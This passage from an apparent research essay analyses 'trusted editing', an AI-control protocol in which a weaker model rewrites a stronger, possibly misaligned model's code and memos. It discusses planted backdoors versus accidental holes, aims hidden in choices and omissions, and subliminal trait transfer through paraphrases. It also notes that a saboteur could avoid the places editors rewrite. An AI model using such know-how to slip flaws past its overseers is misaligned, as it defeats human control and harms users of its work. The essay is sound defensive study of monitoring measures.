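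The two kinds of result are consistent because the studies started with different code. Between a quarter and a third of the programs in the *Reflexion* study were insecure at first, so revision had many problems to fix. Shukla and colleagues chose code with no known vulnerabilities, so revision could only leave its security unchanged or make it worse. As with the break-even point for correctness, an editor is most likely to do harm when the strong model already writes secure code.

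### How much of this applies to a single edit

The editor normally works on each draft once, so the rise from 2.1 to 6.2 doesn't apply directly. The results from the early rounds are more relevant, as they are for the repeated document edits that Laban and colleagues studied.

An editing model can introduce security holes in its first or second revision. In one series of revisions aimed at speed, GPT-4o's first revision removed a bounds check, which keeps a program inside its allotted memory. In another series, which began with a vague request to improve the code, the second revision simplified a database query and removed the protection that stops the database from running a customer's input as a command. Translating code between languages also takes a single pass, and the models weakened existing protections in more than a third of patched files when they did this.

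The most damaging prompts asked for new features, which a developer would not need from a trusted editor. The security prompts are closer to the editor's job, and they led to 38 vulnerabilities in 100 revisions. An editor that made one careful pass might do better than that average, since the net improvements came mostly early on. Its drafts would also already contain some vulnerabilities, and it might remove a few.

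However, even if the editor edits each draft only once, it may edit the same program many times, because companies keep changing their software. Each change by the strong model may give the editor another chance to rewrite the surrounding code. A file that changes twenty times in a year could be edited twenty times. Limiting the editor to the lines that the strong model has just written would reduce this rewriting, but would also leave the editor less free to remove a flaw that depends on older code.

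### Accidental holes and planted ones

A developer might accept these bugs, reasoning that an honest editor makes them at random. A strong model that plants a backdoor chooses a place where it will be useful, hides it from tests and knows how to use it, whereas an honest editor's bug could be anywhere and nobody knows it exists. Of the four slips in `read_quantity`, three only annoy customers or crash the program.

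The argument holds for most bugs in most software. A misaligned heading or a wrongly rounded price is a nuisance that doesn't help an attacker. The argument is much weaker for security-critical code, where a large share of the lines exist only to refuse something. If the editor damages one of those lines, it often opens a hole that an attacker can use without knowing how it got there. For example, anyone could find the hole in the wholesaler's order form by typing a minus sign.

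The editor's mistakes also follow patterns. In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, 42.7% of the vulnerabilities from prompts about speed involved memory safety, while 30.4% of those from prompts about features came from interference between parts of a program running at the same time. A safety check slows the program and adds a line, so removing it is one way for an editor to make code faster or simpler. If a developer uses the same editor on everything, the same kind of mistake may appear in many programs, and an attacker who finds it in one will know to look for it in the others.

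Testing makes the editor's accidental bugs more like the bugs a saboteur would design to stay hidden during ordinary use. Tests catch the bugs that affect ordinary use and the developer fixes them, so the bugs that reach users are mostly ones that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

An accidental security hole is sometimes indistinguishable from a deliberate backdoor. In a third example from Chen and colleagues, someone asked for a shortcut for administrators, and the model added a route through the program that skipped the permission checks. The same lines would be a backdoor if the strong model had written them on purpose.

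The planted flaw keeps one large advantage, which is that its author doesn't have to search for it. Let $b$ be the chance that a draft contains a backdoor and $s$ the chance that editing removes it. Let $a$ be the chance that the edit adds an exploitable hole and $k$ the chance that an attacker finds and uses that hole. If every surviving backdoor gets used, and both kinds of attack do equal harm, then editing lowers the risk when

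$$bs > ak$$

As an invented example, suppose that 1 draft in 100 contains a backdoor, editing removes half of the backdoors, and editing adds an exploitable hole to 2 drafts in 100. Then $bs$ is 0.005. For an internal tool that few people can reach, $k$ might be 0.1, which makes $ak$ 0.002, so editing removes more risk than it adds. For a login page that anyone on the internet can probe, $k$ might be 0.5, which makes $ak$ 0.01, so editing adds twice as much risk as it removes. AI models that are good at finding vulnerabilities will raise $k$ wherever attackers have access to them.

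Assuming that accidental holes and planted backdoors do equal harm favours the case against editing. A thief who finds the minus sign steals from one wholesaler, but a capable model that planted backdoors in many systems might be able to use them together. A developer who fears that outcome should give $bs$ much more weight and could reasonably accept many accidental holes to prevent it, while one who worries mainly about ordinary crime has less reason to let a weaker model rewrite a login page that already works.

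## When the harm lies in the choices and not in the wording

An editor could correct a missing check or a wrong comparison if it found the line containing the mistake. A harmful aim that survives the edit lies in the author's choices about what to compare, how much each thing should count and what to leave out, so there is no particular line for the editor to correct.

### Four levels of a draft

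An author's aims can shape a draft at four levels. In a memo that recommends a supplier, they might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | One bid is "proven" and the other is "cheap" |
| Local logic | A sum, or the step from one sentence to the next |
| Overall design | Which criteria count, and how heavily |
| Recommendation and omissions | Which company should win, and which ones the memo never mentions |

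An editor told to keep the substance will change the first two levels. The other two are the substance, so the editor leaves them unchanged, much as a faithful rewrite of code keeps a flaw in the original.

Harm in software can also lie in the design. Suppose the strong model builds a hotel's booking system around one company's database service in a way that makes switching very expensive. Even if the editor rewrote every function well, the hotel would still depend on that company.

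### A memo about lifts

Suppose a council needs a company to maintain the lifts in its 40 buildings. The strong model collects the bids, scores two invented companies out of 10 and multiplies each score by a weight:

| Criterion | Weight | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20% | 9 | 6 |
| Speed of repairs | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| Experience in the council's buildings | 30% | 3 | 9 |
| Size of company | 30% | 5 | 9 |
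| Weighted total | | 5.8 | 8.0 |

The draft memo ends with "Birch's unrivalled knowledge of our buildings makes it the only safe choice, as its score of 8.2 confirms." The editor checks the arithmetic, removes the sales talk and writes, "Birch scores 8.0 and Alder 5.8. Birch's lead comes from its size and its experience in the council's buildings."

The new version is accurate and much fairer in tone, but it still recommends Birch. If price and speed counted for 40% each and the other two criteria for 10% each, Alder would win by 7.6 to 7.0 with the same scores. The choice of weights decided the result, and the editor treated the weights as part of the substance.

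Birch is also the council's current contractor, so no other company could have scored well on experience in those buildings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises public buyers to avoid excessive requirements for turnover or previous experience and not to favour incumbents. That advice might be a reason to question the weights, but a council whose elderly tenants depend on the lifts could honestly prefer a contractor that knows the machines. Unusual weights don't prove a bad motive, and there is no neutral set for the editor to restore. If the editor picks its own weights, it replaces the stronger model's judgement with its own, even though the council may have wanted the stronger model for its judgement.

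Omissions are even harder for the editor to correct. Suppose the strong model considered only companies with a turnover above £20 million, which ruled out a third company, Cedar. The memo doesn't mention Cedar, so an editor that has only the memo can't score Cedar. Even an editor that wrote a new memo from the task description would miss Cedar if it started from the strong model's shortlist.

The edit may even help Birch, because it removes the phrase "the only safe choice", which might have made a councillor suspicious, and leaves a calm paragraph with correct arithmetic.

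### Slanted news with accurate facts

Researchers who study the news call this kind of influence framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) describe it as shaping how people interpret events through selective emphasis and omission. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with AI-written news, which found that framing can influence readers even when the facts stay the same. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) notes that traditional fact-checking tools have trouble detecting framing because it can mislead without any outright falsehood.

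*Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025), a project on removing bias from news articles, resembles trusted editing quite closely. The researchers split articles into 552,883 paragraphs and used language models to look for signs of bias, including loaded language, emotional appeals, selective framing and the omission of critical information. The models then rephrased the paragraphs they had flagged, with instructions to reduce the bias while preserving the original information and context.

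Rephrasing can tone down loaded language and emotional appeals, but it can't restore a missing fact. The paragraph doesn't contain that fact, and an instruction to preserve the original information gives the model no reason to look for more. A model that is given one paragraph at a time also can't detect whether the article quotes four people on one side and nobody on the other.

An editor might add a slant of its own. Pastorino and Moosavi compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries by people, and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, especially on science and public health. An editor would probably add less framing, because editing leaves out less than summarising does, but an editor that shortens a report still has to choose what to drop.

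### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Research on training models suggests that wording can carry something no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the output has nothing to do with them. Wording may therefore be harder to edit than the memo and the news articles make it look, and the editor may do less good there.

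In the best-known experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. They report that misalignment, meaning harmful or unwanted aims, can pass between models in the same way.

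Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether faithful paraphrases could do the same. This is closer to an editor's work, because the paraphraser can change the wording but not the meaning. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, without distorting them.

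A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words linked to the animal. For the two animals with the largest effects, a third model rechecked the paraphrases and rejected only about 2%. The researchers trained a student on 10,000 pairs of original sentences and paraphrases, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

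They also ran a harder version for two of the animals, in which every original sentence insulted the animal that the teacher loved. A teacher that loved dolphins, for example, had to paraphrase a claim that dolphins terrorise other sea creatures. The table shows how much more often students named the animal than students of a teacher with no preference, in percentage points:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
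|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The owl result could be chance. The insults barely affected how well the preference passed on. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because when a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, the student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, not significantly more than the 31.8% before training. In their checks, Gisler and colleagues found only nine paraphrases where a teacher had softened or reversed an insult. But no person checked whether the paraphrases as a whole were faithful, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

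### How a paraphrase could carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases of a standard training dataset. They also offered an explanation.

While a model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Telling the model that it loves tigers shifts those numbers in a fairly consistent direction. If $h(x)$ is the list for an input $x$, the average shift is

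$$v = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[h_{\text{tiger}}(x) - h_{\text{neutral}}(x)\right]$$

This is called a steering vector because adding it to an ordinary model's activations pushes the model towards the trait. Blank and colleagues found that a student trained on the teacher's output learns a vector close to $v$. When they removed $v$ from the teacher while it wrote number sequences, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the vector explains much but not all of the transfer.

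According to this account, adding $v$ makes the model more inclined to write about tigers, which filters can catch. It also slightly changes the model's other choices of words or numbers, in ways that are specific to that model and have no visible connection with tigers. A student built from the same model can learn to imitate those small changes by acquiring $v$, which also gives it the liking for tigers. A different model represents concepts differently, so learning the same choices is much less likely to make it like tigers.

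### When a clean model does the rewriting

In both paraphrase experiments, the model with the preference did the paraphrasing. The experiments show that a paraphrase can carry the preferences of the model that wrote it, which is reassuring if that model is trustworthy. They don't show that paraphrasing fails when the editor doesn't have the preference.

In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote sentences and GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased them. But nobody gave Claude a preference, so the results can't show whether one would have survived the paraphrasing. A proper test would give the first writer a preference, have a neutral model paraphrase its text, and train a copy of the first writer on the paraphrases.

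The closest thing to that test is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a hidden preference still reached the trained models after a different model had paraphrased every example. However, Gisler and colleagues say that in earlier work by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, the text still contained associations with the preferred subject after filtering. If that was also true in *Phantom Transfer*, the preference could have survived in the meaning of the text, which a paraphrase is supposed to keep.

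There is also evidence that transmission through wording is fragile. Gisler and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) weakened it by rewording the student's task prompts so that they no longer matched the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi's group and another group both found that the trait disappeared when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also reworded the prompts, but traits often still got through. None of these changes altered the teacher's answers, which are what an editor would rewrite.

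Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in number sequences mainly to a few places where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. A clean editor that uses its own words should overwrite many of those places and so weaken the signal, but nobody has shown that the signal in ordinary prose works the same way.

Transmission also depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number sequences and counted those that named the teacher's animal more readily than any comparison student did:

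| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a preference can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually weak. If some of the strong model's signal remains after the editor's rewriting, a new version of the strong model is most at risk of picking it up.

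Some trace of the original author can survive a rewrite by another model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chatbots had written a text. The patterns that distinguished the chatbots persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the patterns are partly in the content. Identifying a text's author doesn't show that the text can transmit the author's preferences, though, so this is better evidence for the lasting effect of a model's choices than for subliminal learning.

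The training method also matters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is typically absent when training can adjust the whole model, but can be strong under low-rank adaptation, a method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how the model can change. But Tang and colleagues got transfer without that restriction in a model with 160 million parameters. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's service, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method.

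It isn't clear how far results about animals apply to harmful aims. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that experiments like these can't tell whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. Blank and colleagues observed that a student never names cats as its least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference. But Yanagisawa and colleagues, unlike Cloud and colleagues, couldn't reliably pass on misalignment.

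### Outputs that people use and outputs that train models

Subliminal learning matters only if someone trains a model on the edited text. A councillor who reads a paraphrase by a dolphin-loving model won't become fonder of dolphins, and a computer runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called. When people or computers use the output directly, the strong model can advance its aims only through choices such as the weights in the lift memo.

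When a model trains on the edited text, a signal hidden in the wording may also affect it, but the choices still matter. A model that trains on thousands of memos like the one about lifts will probably learn to weight experience heavily, because that is the pattern in the examples. Text edited for people to read can also become training data later, for instance if the council keeps its edited memos and uses them to train an assistant.

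A developer who trains on edited text can still catch a problem by examining the new model before using it. Egan and colleagues train copies of one model on several kinds of output from the same teacher and look for a change that all the copies share. Exaggerating that change makes the trait the copies picked up from the teacher obvious, and removing it suppresses the trait. In their tests, the method found animal preferences without the researchers having to specify which animal to look for, and it barely affected the copies' other abilities.

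Yanagisawa and colleagues discourage the student from moving away from its original behaviour early in training. In tests with worked mathematics solutions, this cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. Feng and colleagues found that penalties during training can instead strengthen the transfer, so the details of the penalty probably matter a lot.

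The council has no such second chance with the memo. Once it signs with Birch, there is no new model to examine, and the memo on file gives accurate reasons for the decision.

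## How much the editor should change, and how far behind it can be

No amount of rewriting would have put Cedar back on the council's shortlist, but many hidden flaws sit in particular lines of code. Supporters and critics of trusted editing disagree about how much the editor should change in those cases. Supporters expect a moderate rewrite to remove much of the harm and break few working programs. Critics expect a light edit to leave the flaw in place, and a heavy one to lower the work to the quality the editor could have produced by itself.

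A small calculation shows what would have to be true for each side to be right. The numbers are invented for illustration, though a few are close to measured ones.

### A program in ten parts

Suppose a program has ten parts of equal size and fails if any of them is wrong. 90 in 100 of the strong model's drafts work. One draft in 100 also has a part with a hidden flaw that doesn't affect ordinary use. The editor keeps the draft's approach and rewrites one part (a light edit), five parts (a moderate edit) or all ten (a complete edit).

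Every part that the editor rewrites has a chance $\beta$ of breaking the program. Let $\beta$ be 2% if the capability gap is small and 5% if it is large. If the editor rewrites a share $m$ of the draft, the share of programs that still work is

$$W(m) = 0.9\,(1-\beta)^{10m}$$

To remove the flaw, the editor has to rewrite the flawed part and change it enough. Let $g(m)$ be the chance that the editor rewrites the flawed part when it rewrites a fraction $m$ of the draft, and assume that rewriting that part has an 80% chance of removing the flaw. Supporters think an editor starts with the strangest code and that flaws tend to be there, so $g$ should rise quickly. One curve with that shape is $g(m) = 1-(1-m)^2$, which reaches 75% when the editor has rewritten half the draft.

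An editor working alone has to find an approach and write all ten parts. Suppose it finds a sound approach 85% of the time if the gap is small and 45% of the time if the gap is large.

| | Programs that work, small gap | Programs that work, large gap | Chance that a hidden flaw remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched draft | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Light edit | 88 | 86 | 85% |
| Moderate edit | 81 | 70 | 40% |
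| Complete rewrite | 74 | 54 | 20% |
| Editor alone | 69 | 27 | 0% |

The small gap is about as wide as the one between Claude and GPT-5.5 in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. The large-gap editor's last two scores are close to Qwen3-4B's on competition-style problems, with and without GPT-5.6 Sol's plans. The 0% in the last row is right only if the editor is honest and adds no security holes by accident. The calculation also leaves out ordinary mistakes that the editor fixes, so it slightly understates the benefit of editing.

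Which row is best depends on how bad a surviving flaw is. Suppose it does as much harm as 25 working programs do good, or as much as 50. Subtracting the harm gives these net values per 100 drafts:

| | Small gap, harm of 25 | Large gap, harm of 25 | Small gap, harm of 50 | Large gap, harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched draft | 65 | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Light edit | 67 | 64 | 46 | 43 |
| Moderate edit | 71 | 60 | 61 | 50 |
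| Complete rewrite | 69 | 49 | 64 | 44 |
| Editor alone | 69 | 27 | 69 | 27 |

When the gap between the two models is small, a moderate edit is best if the harm is 25, but if the harm is 50 the developer does better to drop the strong model and let the editor work alone. When the gap is large, leaving the draft untouched is best at a harm of 25, and a moderate edit is best at 50.

Editing can still be the best choice when the gap is large. On these numbers, some editing is best when one flaw does as much harm as about 12 to 30 working programs do good if the gap is small, and about 30 to 135 if it is large. The range is wider for the weaker editor because its own work is such a poor alternative. The developer still ends up with less. When a flaw does as much harm as 50 working programs do good, the best result is 69 with the better editor and 50 with the weaker one.

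### What a moderate edit needs

These results depend heavily on the supporters' curve. Critics would expect the flaw to be in a plain line that the editor is unlikely to change, like the comparison `d < 30` in the refund function. One curve that fits this view is $g(m) = m^2$, which gives the editor only a 25% chance of reaching the flawed part when it has rewritten half the draft.

The moderate edit then removes 20% of flaws instead of 60%, and it is never the best choice. With a small gap and a harm of 25, its net value falls from 71 to 61, below the untouched draft's 65. With a large gap and a harm of 50, its net value falls from 50 to 30. A complete rewrite still scores 44 in that case, slightly above the untouched draft's 40, because an editor that rewrites everything can't miss the flawed part.

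In this model, however large the gap or the harm, a partial rewrite can be the best choice only if the editor finds the flawed part more often than chance, so that rewriting half the draft catches more than half of the flaws. If the editor picked parts at random, each part it rewrote would remove the same amount of harm on average. But the early rewrites would break more working programs than the later ones, because more programs would still be working. So if rewriting half the draft were worthwhile, rewriting all of it would be better.

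The supporters' case for moderate editing therefore needs an editor with some sense of where the flaw is, even if it can't say what the flaw is. This is easier than recognising the flaw, but a weaker editor is probably worse at it. The calculation used the same curve for both editors, which makes the one with the large gap look better than it should.

Sending the editor to the strangest code first also has a drawback. Delicate correct code looks strange too, as the `lost` variable did in the sensor program. If the editor is most likely to break the strange parts, the breakage comes early along with the removal, and a moderate edit loses some of its advantage.

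### A fair trial for the editor alone

In the calculation, the editor had only one attempt when it worked alone. But editing uses two models, and a developer could spend the same money having the editor check its own program. For GPT-5.5, this check helped about as much as having Claude's drafts.

If a second look raised the small-gap editor's own score from 69 to 80, editing the draft would never be the best choice, however much the editor changed. The untouched draft would be best if a flaw were as bad as losing fewer than 10 working programs, and using the editor alone would be best if a flaw were worse than that. With a large gap, a second look would have to help far more to eliminate the range of harms in which editing is best. Even if it raised the weaker editor's own score from 27 to 35, editing would still be best when a flaw is as bad as losing between about 30 and 94 working programs.

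*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about how to use a fixed number of attempts. It compares repairing a program with writing more programs from scratch and keeping any that pass the tests. GPT-4 did about 5% better when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each, it did about 3% worse than with 22 fresh attempts. Writing more programs is a weaker option in trusted editing, because a developer without good tests can't pick the best of 20. Still, the editor should get more than one try at the task on its own before anyone concludes that the strong model's draft is indispensable.

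### Whether bigger edits break more

Researchers have measured how often models of different sizes break correct work. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, asked models to fix 1,512 programs that had nothing wrong with them:

| Model | Left the program alone | Broke the program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 15.5% |
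| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.7% | 21.5% |

Breakage falls only slowly as editors get larger. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest model but broke four-fifths as many programs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the most, although it was slightly better than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen at repairing faulty programs. A developer therefore can't tell from an editor's repair score how often it will break working programs.

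These programs were reference solutions to published problems, and a strong model's unusual drafts might be harder to edit without breaking. Still, even the smallest model left four out of five correct programs working, which is somewhat encouraging for using an editor much weaker than the model it edits.

Results from Zhan and colleagues fit less well with the assumption that breakage rises steadily with the share rewritten. They tested two existing methods for making a model's repairs smaller. With ordinary training on test results, the 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 13.8 lines per repair, and the two methods cut this to 3.7 and 2.9. The share of correct programs that the model broke barely moved, from 17.8% to 18.8% and 18.2%. On the two larger models, smaller repairs came with slightly more breakage. The comparison is loose because the line counts come from faulty programs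 and the breakage from correct ones, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from the decision to change a correct program at all, since one wrong line can break it.

If that is so, a light edit may be the worst of the three options, because it would carry much of the risk of breaking the program but affect few of the flaws. A heavier edit would add less risk than the formula for $W(m)$ implies, at least over a range of a few lines, though nobody in the study deliberately rewrote half a program.

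Edit size is also a weak predictor of whether a repair works. When Zhan and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same task, the correlation between smaller edits and passing the tests was 0.13 for one model and 0.14 for another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

### What a weaker repairer lacks

In Olausson's study, the same model always wrote and repaired the program, and the experiment varied who explained the mistake. Xiang and colleagues cite the study as finding that repair is worthwhile when the repairing model is stronger than the writer, but it didn't test that.

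In each trial run by Olausson and colleagues, a model wrote a program and ran it against tests. If the program failed, the model tried again using an explanation of the fault, based on the error message. Code Llama and GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations than when they wrote their own. The researchers then had 16 people explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%. About 40% of GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong, compared with 9% of the human ones.

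These models are long out of date, but the pattern is relevant to how far the editor can lag behind the strong model. A model can often make a repair that it couldn't have worked out itself. As an editor falls behind the strong model, it probably loses the ability to diagnose mistakes before it loses the ability to write the corrected line. In trusted editing, the easiest source of a better diagnosis is the strong model, which has no reason to explain a flaw it planted.

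Accurate corrections don't help every model. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models write a short program describing how a lock in a real operating system behaves. He compared each description with 28 recorded steps of the real lock, showed the model every step it had got wrong along with the right answer, and asked for a rewrite. Opus 4.8 went from 25 correct steps to 28, and Fable 5 from 14 to 28. Sonnet 4.6 went from 14 to only 17 in one run but reached 28 in two others. Haiku 4.5 stayed at 6 after three rounds of corrections, the same score as a description in which nothing ever happens, since six of the steps involve no change.

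The result was more worrying for a harder system, Raft, a method by which several computers keep identical records. It had 97 recorded steps. Each model wrote five descriptions and had one chance to repair each one that failed any check. None of the 20 passed every check at first. After repair, four of Fable's and two of Opus's passed, while all five of Haiku's got 93 steps right and failed the same four.

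In three cases, Sonnet fixed the mistakes it had been shown but broke much of the rest. The number of correct steps fell from 95 to 59, from 95 to 47 and from 93 to 47. Dubray treats preserving what already works as a separate skill from fixing defects, and notes that anyone who checked only the reported mistakes would have counted these rewrites as successes. The finding rests on five descriptions and one round, and he asks for a replication before anyone treats it as a fact about Sonnet. But it suggests that a complete rewrite gets riskier as the draft grows, and that an editor can seem close enough to the strong model on a small task but be much too far behind on a large one.

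The study also shows that a model's general reputation can be a poor guide to the gap. Fable was the most capable model in the group, yet its first description of the lock scored far below Opus's and no better than Sonnet's.

Mavalankar, Mansoor and colleagues (2025), in *AuPair*, tested whether good examples could make up for a weak repairer. They collected pairs of programs, each a faulty attempt and an improved version, and showed a model one pair before each of up to 32 repair attempts. They then gave models pairs that other models had produced. Gemma-9B and Gemma-27B, two of Google's smaller models, repaired programs less well than the larger Gemini models whatever examples they saw. Gemma-9B's final programs passed 34% of tests on the easiest problems and 12% on the hardest, while Gemini-1.5-Pro's passed 62% and 35%.

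That comparison exaggerates the difference in repair skill, because many of Gemini-1.5-Pro's first attempts had failed by ignoring formatting instructions, which is easy to fix. Larger models weren't always better either, as Gemma-27B did worse than Gemma-9B on the easiest problems.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measured how the chance of removing a hidden flaw changes with the size of the edit and the capability gap between the models. Olausson's and Mavalankar's groups started only from programs that had failed tests, so their models were alerted to a fault and had no correct drafts to break. Dubray told his models exactly what was wrong, and each one repaired its own work. The closest figure for flaws that nobody pointed out is still the roughly 35% that disappeared in code translation, but that is a single measurement for a very large edit.

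Researchers could run a direct experiment using accidental flaws, so nobody would have to design a backdoor. Public vulnerability records often identify both the flawed code and the patch that fixed it. The researchers would need around 200 such flaws, each with a specification, a set of ordinary tests and a working check for whether the vulnerability remains. With 200, they could reliably distinguish an editor that rewrites the flawed part 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance if the editor rewrites half the draft. Records newer than the models' training data would be best, since an editor might otherwise reproduce a patch it saw in training.

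The procedure could go like this:

1. Have the strong model and several candidate editors write each program from its specification. This shows which programs both can write and which only the strong model can, and so measures the gap on each task.
2. Give the editors the flawed programs mixed with a larger number of patched ones, without labels and without mentioning security flaws.
3. Ask for a light, a moderate or a complete rewrite, and record how much each editor really changed. Instructions do shift this. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), telling models to preserve the code cut unnecessary change by about a third and slightly raised the share of successful repairs.
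4. Record whether the editor touched the flawed lines, whether the flaw survived, whether the ordinary tests still passed and whether the edit added new vulnerabilities.
5. Let each editor write the same programs alone, with the same budget, including a second look at its own work.

Tests should record whether the editor changed the flawed lines separately from whether it removed the flaw, because the first corresponds to $g(m)$ and the second to the invented 80%. An editor that often changes the right lines but keeps the flaw needs a better specification, while one that never reaches those lines needs to rewrite more. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* already scores a repair by both the share of changed lines that were necessary and the share of bugs fixed, so part of the measurement method exists.

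The drafts in this design come mostly from human programmers, and a strong model's code might be harder for an editor to follow. Repeating the test on vulnerabilities that strong models introduced by accident would check this, once enough have been recorded.

A negative result would tell us more than a positive one. If editors reached accidental flaws no more often than chance, the argument for a moderate edit would be much weaker, because a strong model that wanted a flaw to survive could at least put it where accidental flaws survive. If editors did much better than chance, supporters would have a good case that a moderate edit helps with accidental flaws, but a saboteur could still avoid the places that editors tend to rewrite.

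## Whether tests, specifications and restraint prevent the failures

When GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, it couldn't run any code and had to return a program even if it found no fault. Few companies would make a human programmer work under those conditions, so supporters of trusted editing can blame many of the failures on missing checks. Critics reply that a check has to compare the edited version with something. Comparing it with the draft preserves the draft's flaws, while comparing it with a specification requires somebody to write down the details that the editor was missing.

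The refund function shows what is at stake. The shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, and the draft stops a day early. Here are three edits and what three checks would report about each:

| Edited condition for a refund | Comparison with the draft | The developer's four tests | Tests of the policy on days 30 and 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `days < 30` | No difference | Pass | Fail on day 30 |
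| `days <= 30` | Differs on day 30 | Pass | Pass |
| `1 <= days <= 30` | Differs on days 0 and 30 | Pass | Pass |

The second edit is correct. A developer who allowed no differences would reject it and accept the first, which still has the flaw. A developer who relied on the policy tests would reject the first but might accept the third, which denies a refund to anyone who returns an item on the day it arrives.

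### Comparing the edit with the draft

Comparing the edited version's behaviour with the draft's finds many new bugs, including ones that existing tests miss. In Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing study, about a fifth of behaviour changes passed every existing test. But if the editor must keep revising until no differences remain, its version will behave as the draft did, including any hidden flaw.

A model can also make the comparison. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 faulty refactorings that users of three popular Java tools had reported. Of these, 185 produced a program that wouldn't compile and 41 changed what the program did. In one of the 41, the original program read the first item of a list only under a certain condition, but the refactored version always read it and crashed if the list was empty.

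Each model saw the code before and after the refactoring. To get credit for spotting a behaviour change, it had to write a test that exposed the change.

| Model | Share of all 226 caught | Behaviour changes caught, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 40 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 40 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 94.7% | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.5% | 38 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 75.7% | 37 |
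| Phi-4-14B | 27.9% | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0 |

The right-hand column matters more, since a compiler finds the other 185 anyway. GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer, caught as many behaviour changes as GPT-5.4. This helps a developer who trusts only weaker models, but the judge can't be too weak. Phi-4 and Llama did badly, partly because some of their answers weren't in a usable form.

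The programs averaged only 11 lines, and some of the bug reports had been public since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The results also depend on the settings. When the researchers removed the randomness from GPT-5.4's answers, it caught 24 of the 41 behaviour changes instead of 38.

When a program's behaviour had changed, GPT-5.4's most common mistake was to report that nothing had changed. In all five runs, it also accepted one program that didn't compile, and it misstated a Java rule to justify this. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B got that case right every time, so a second judge can be useful even if it is weaker.

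False alarms were fairly rare. Of 50 correct refactorings, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected 7 and GPT-5.4 rejected 2. Large projects were harder. When Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the changed lines from 44 refactorings of real software, its answers for 18 were inconclusive. Whether a change was safe often depended on code elsewhere in the project.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would approve the first refund edit, because that edit does exactly what the draft does.

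### Tests from a specification

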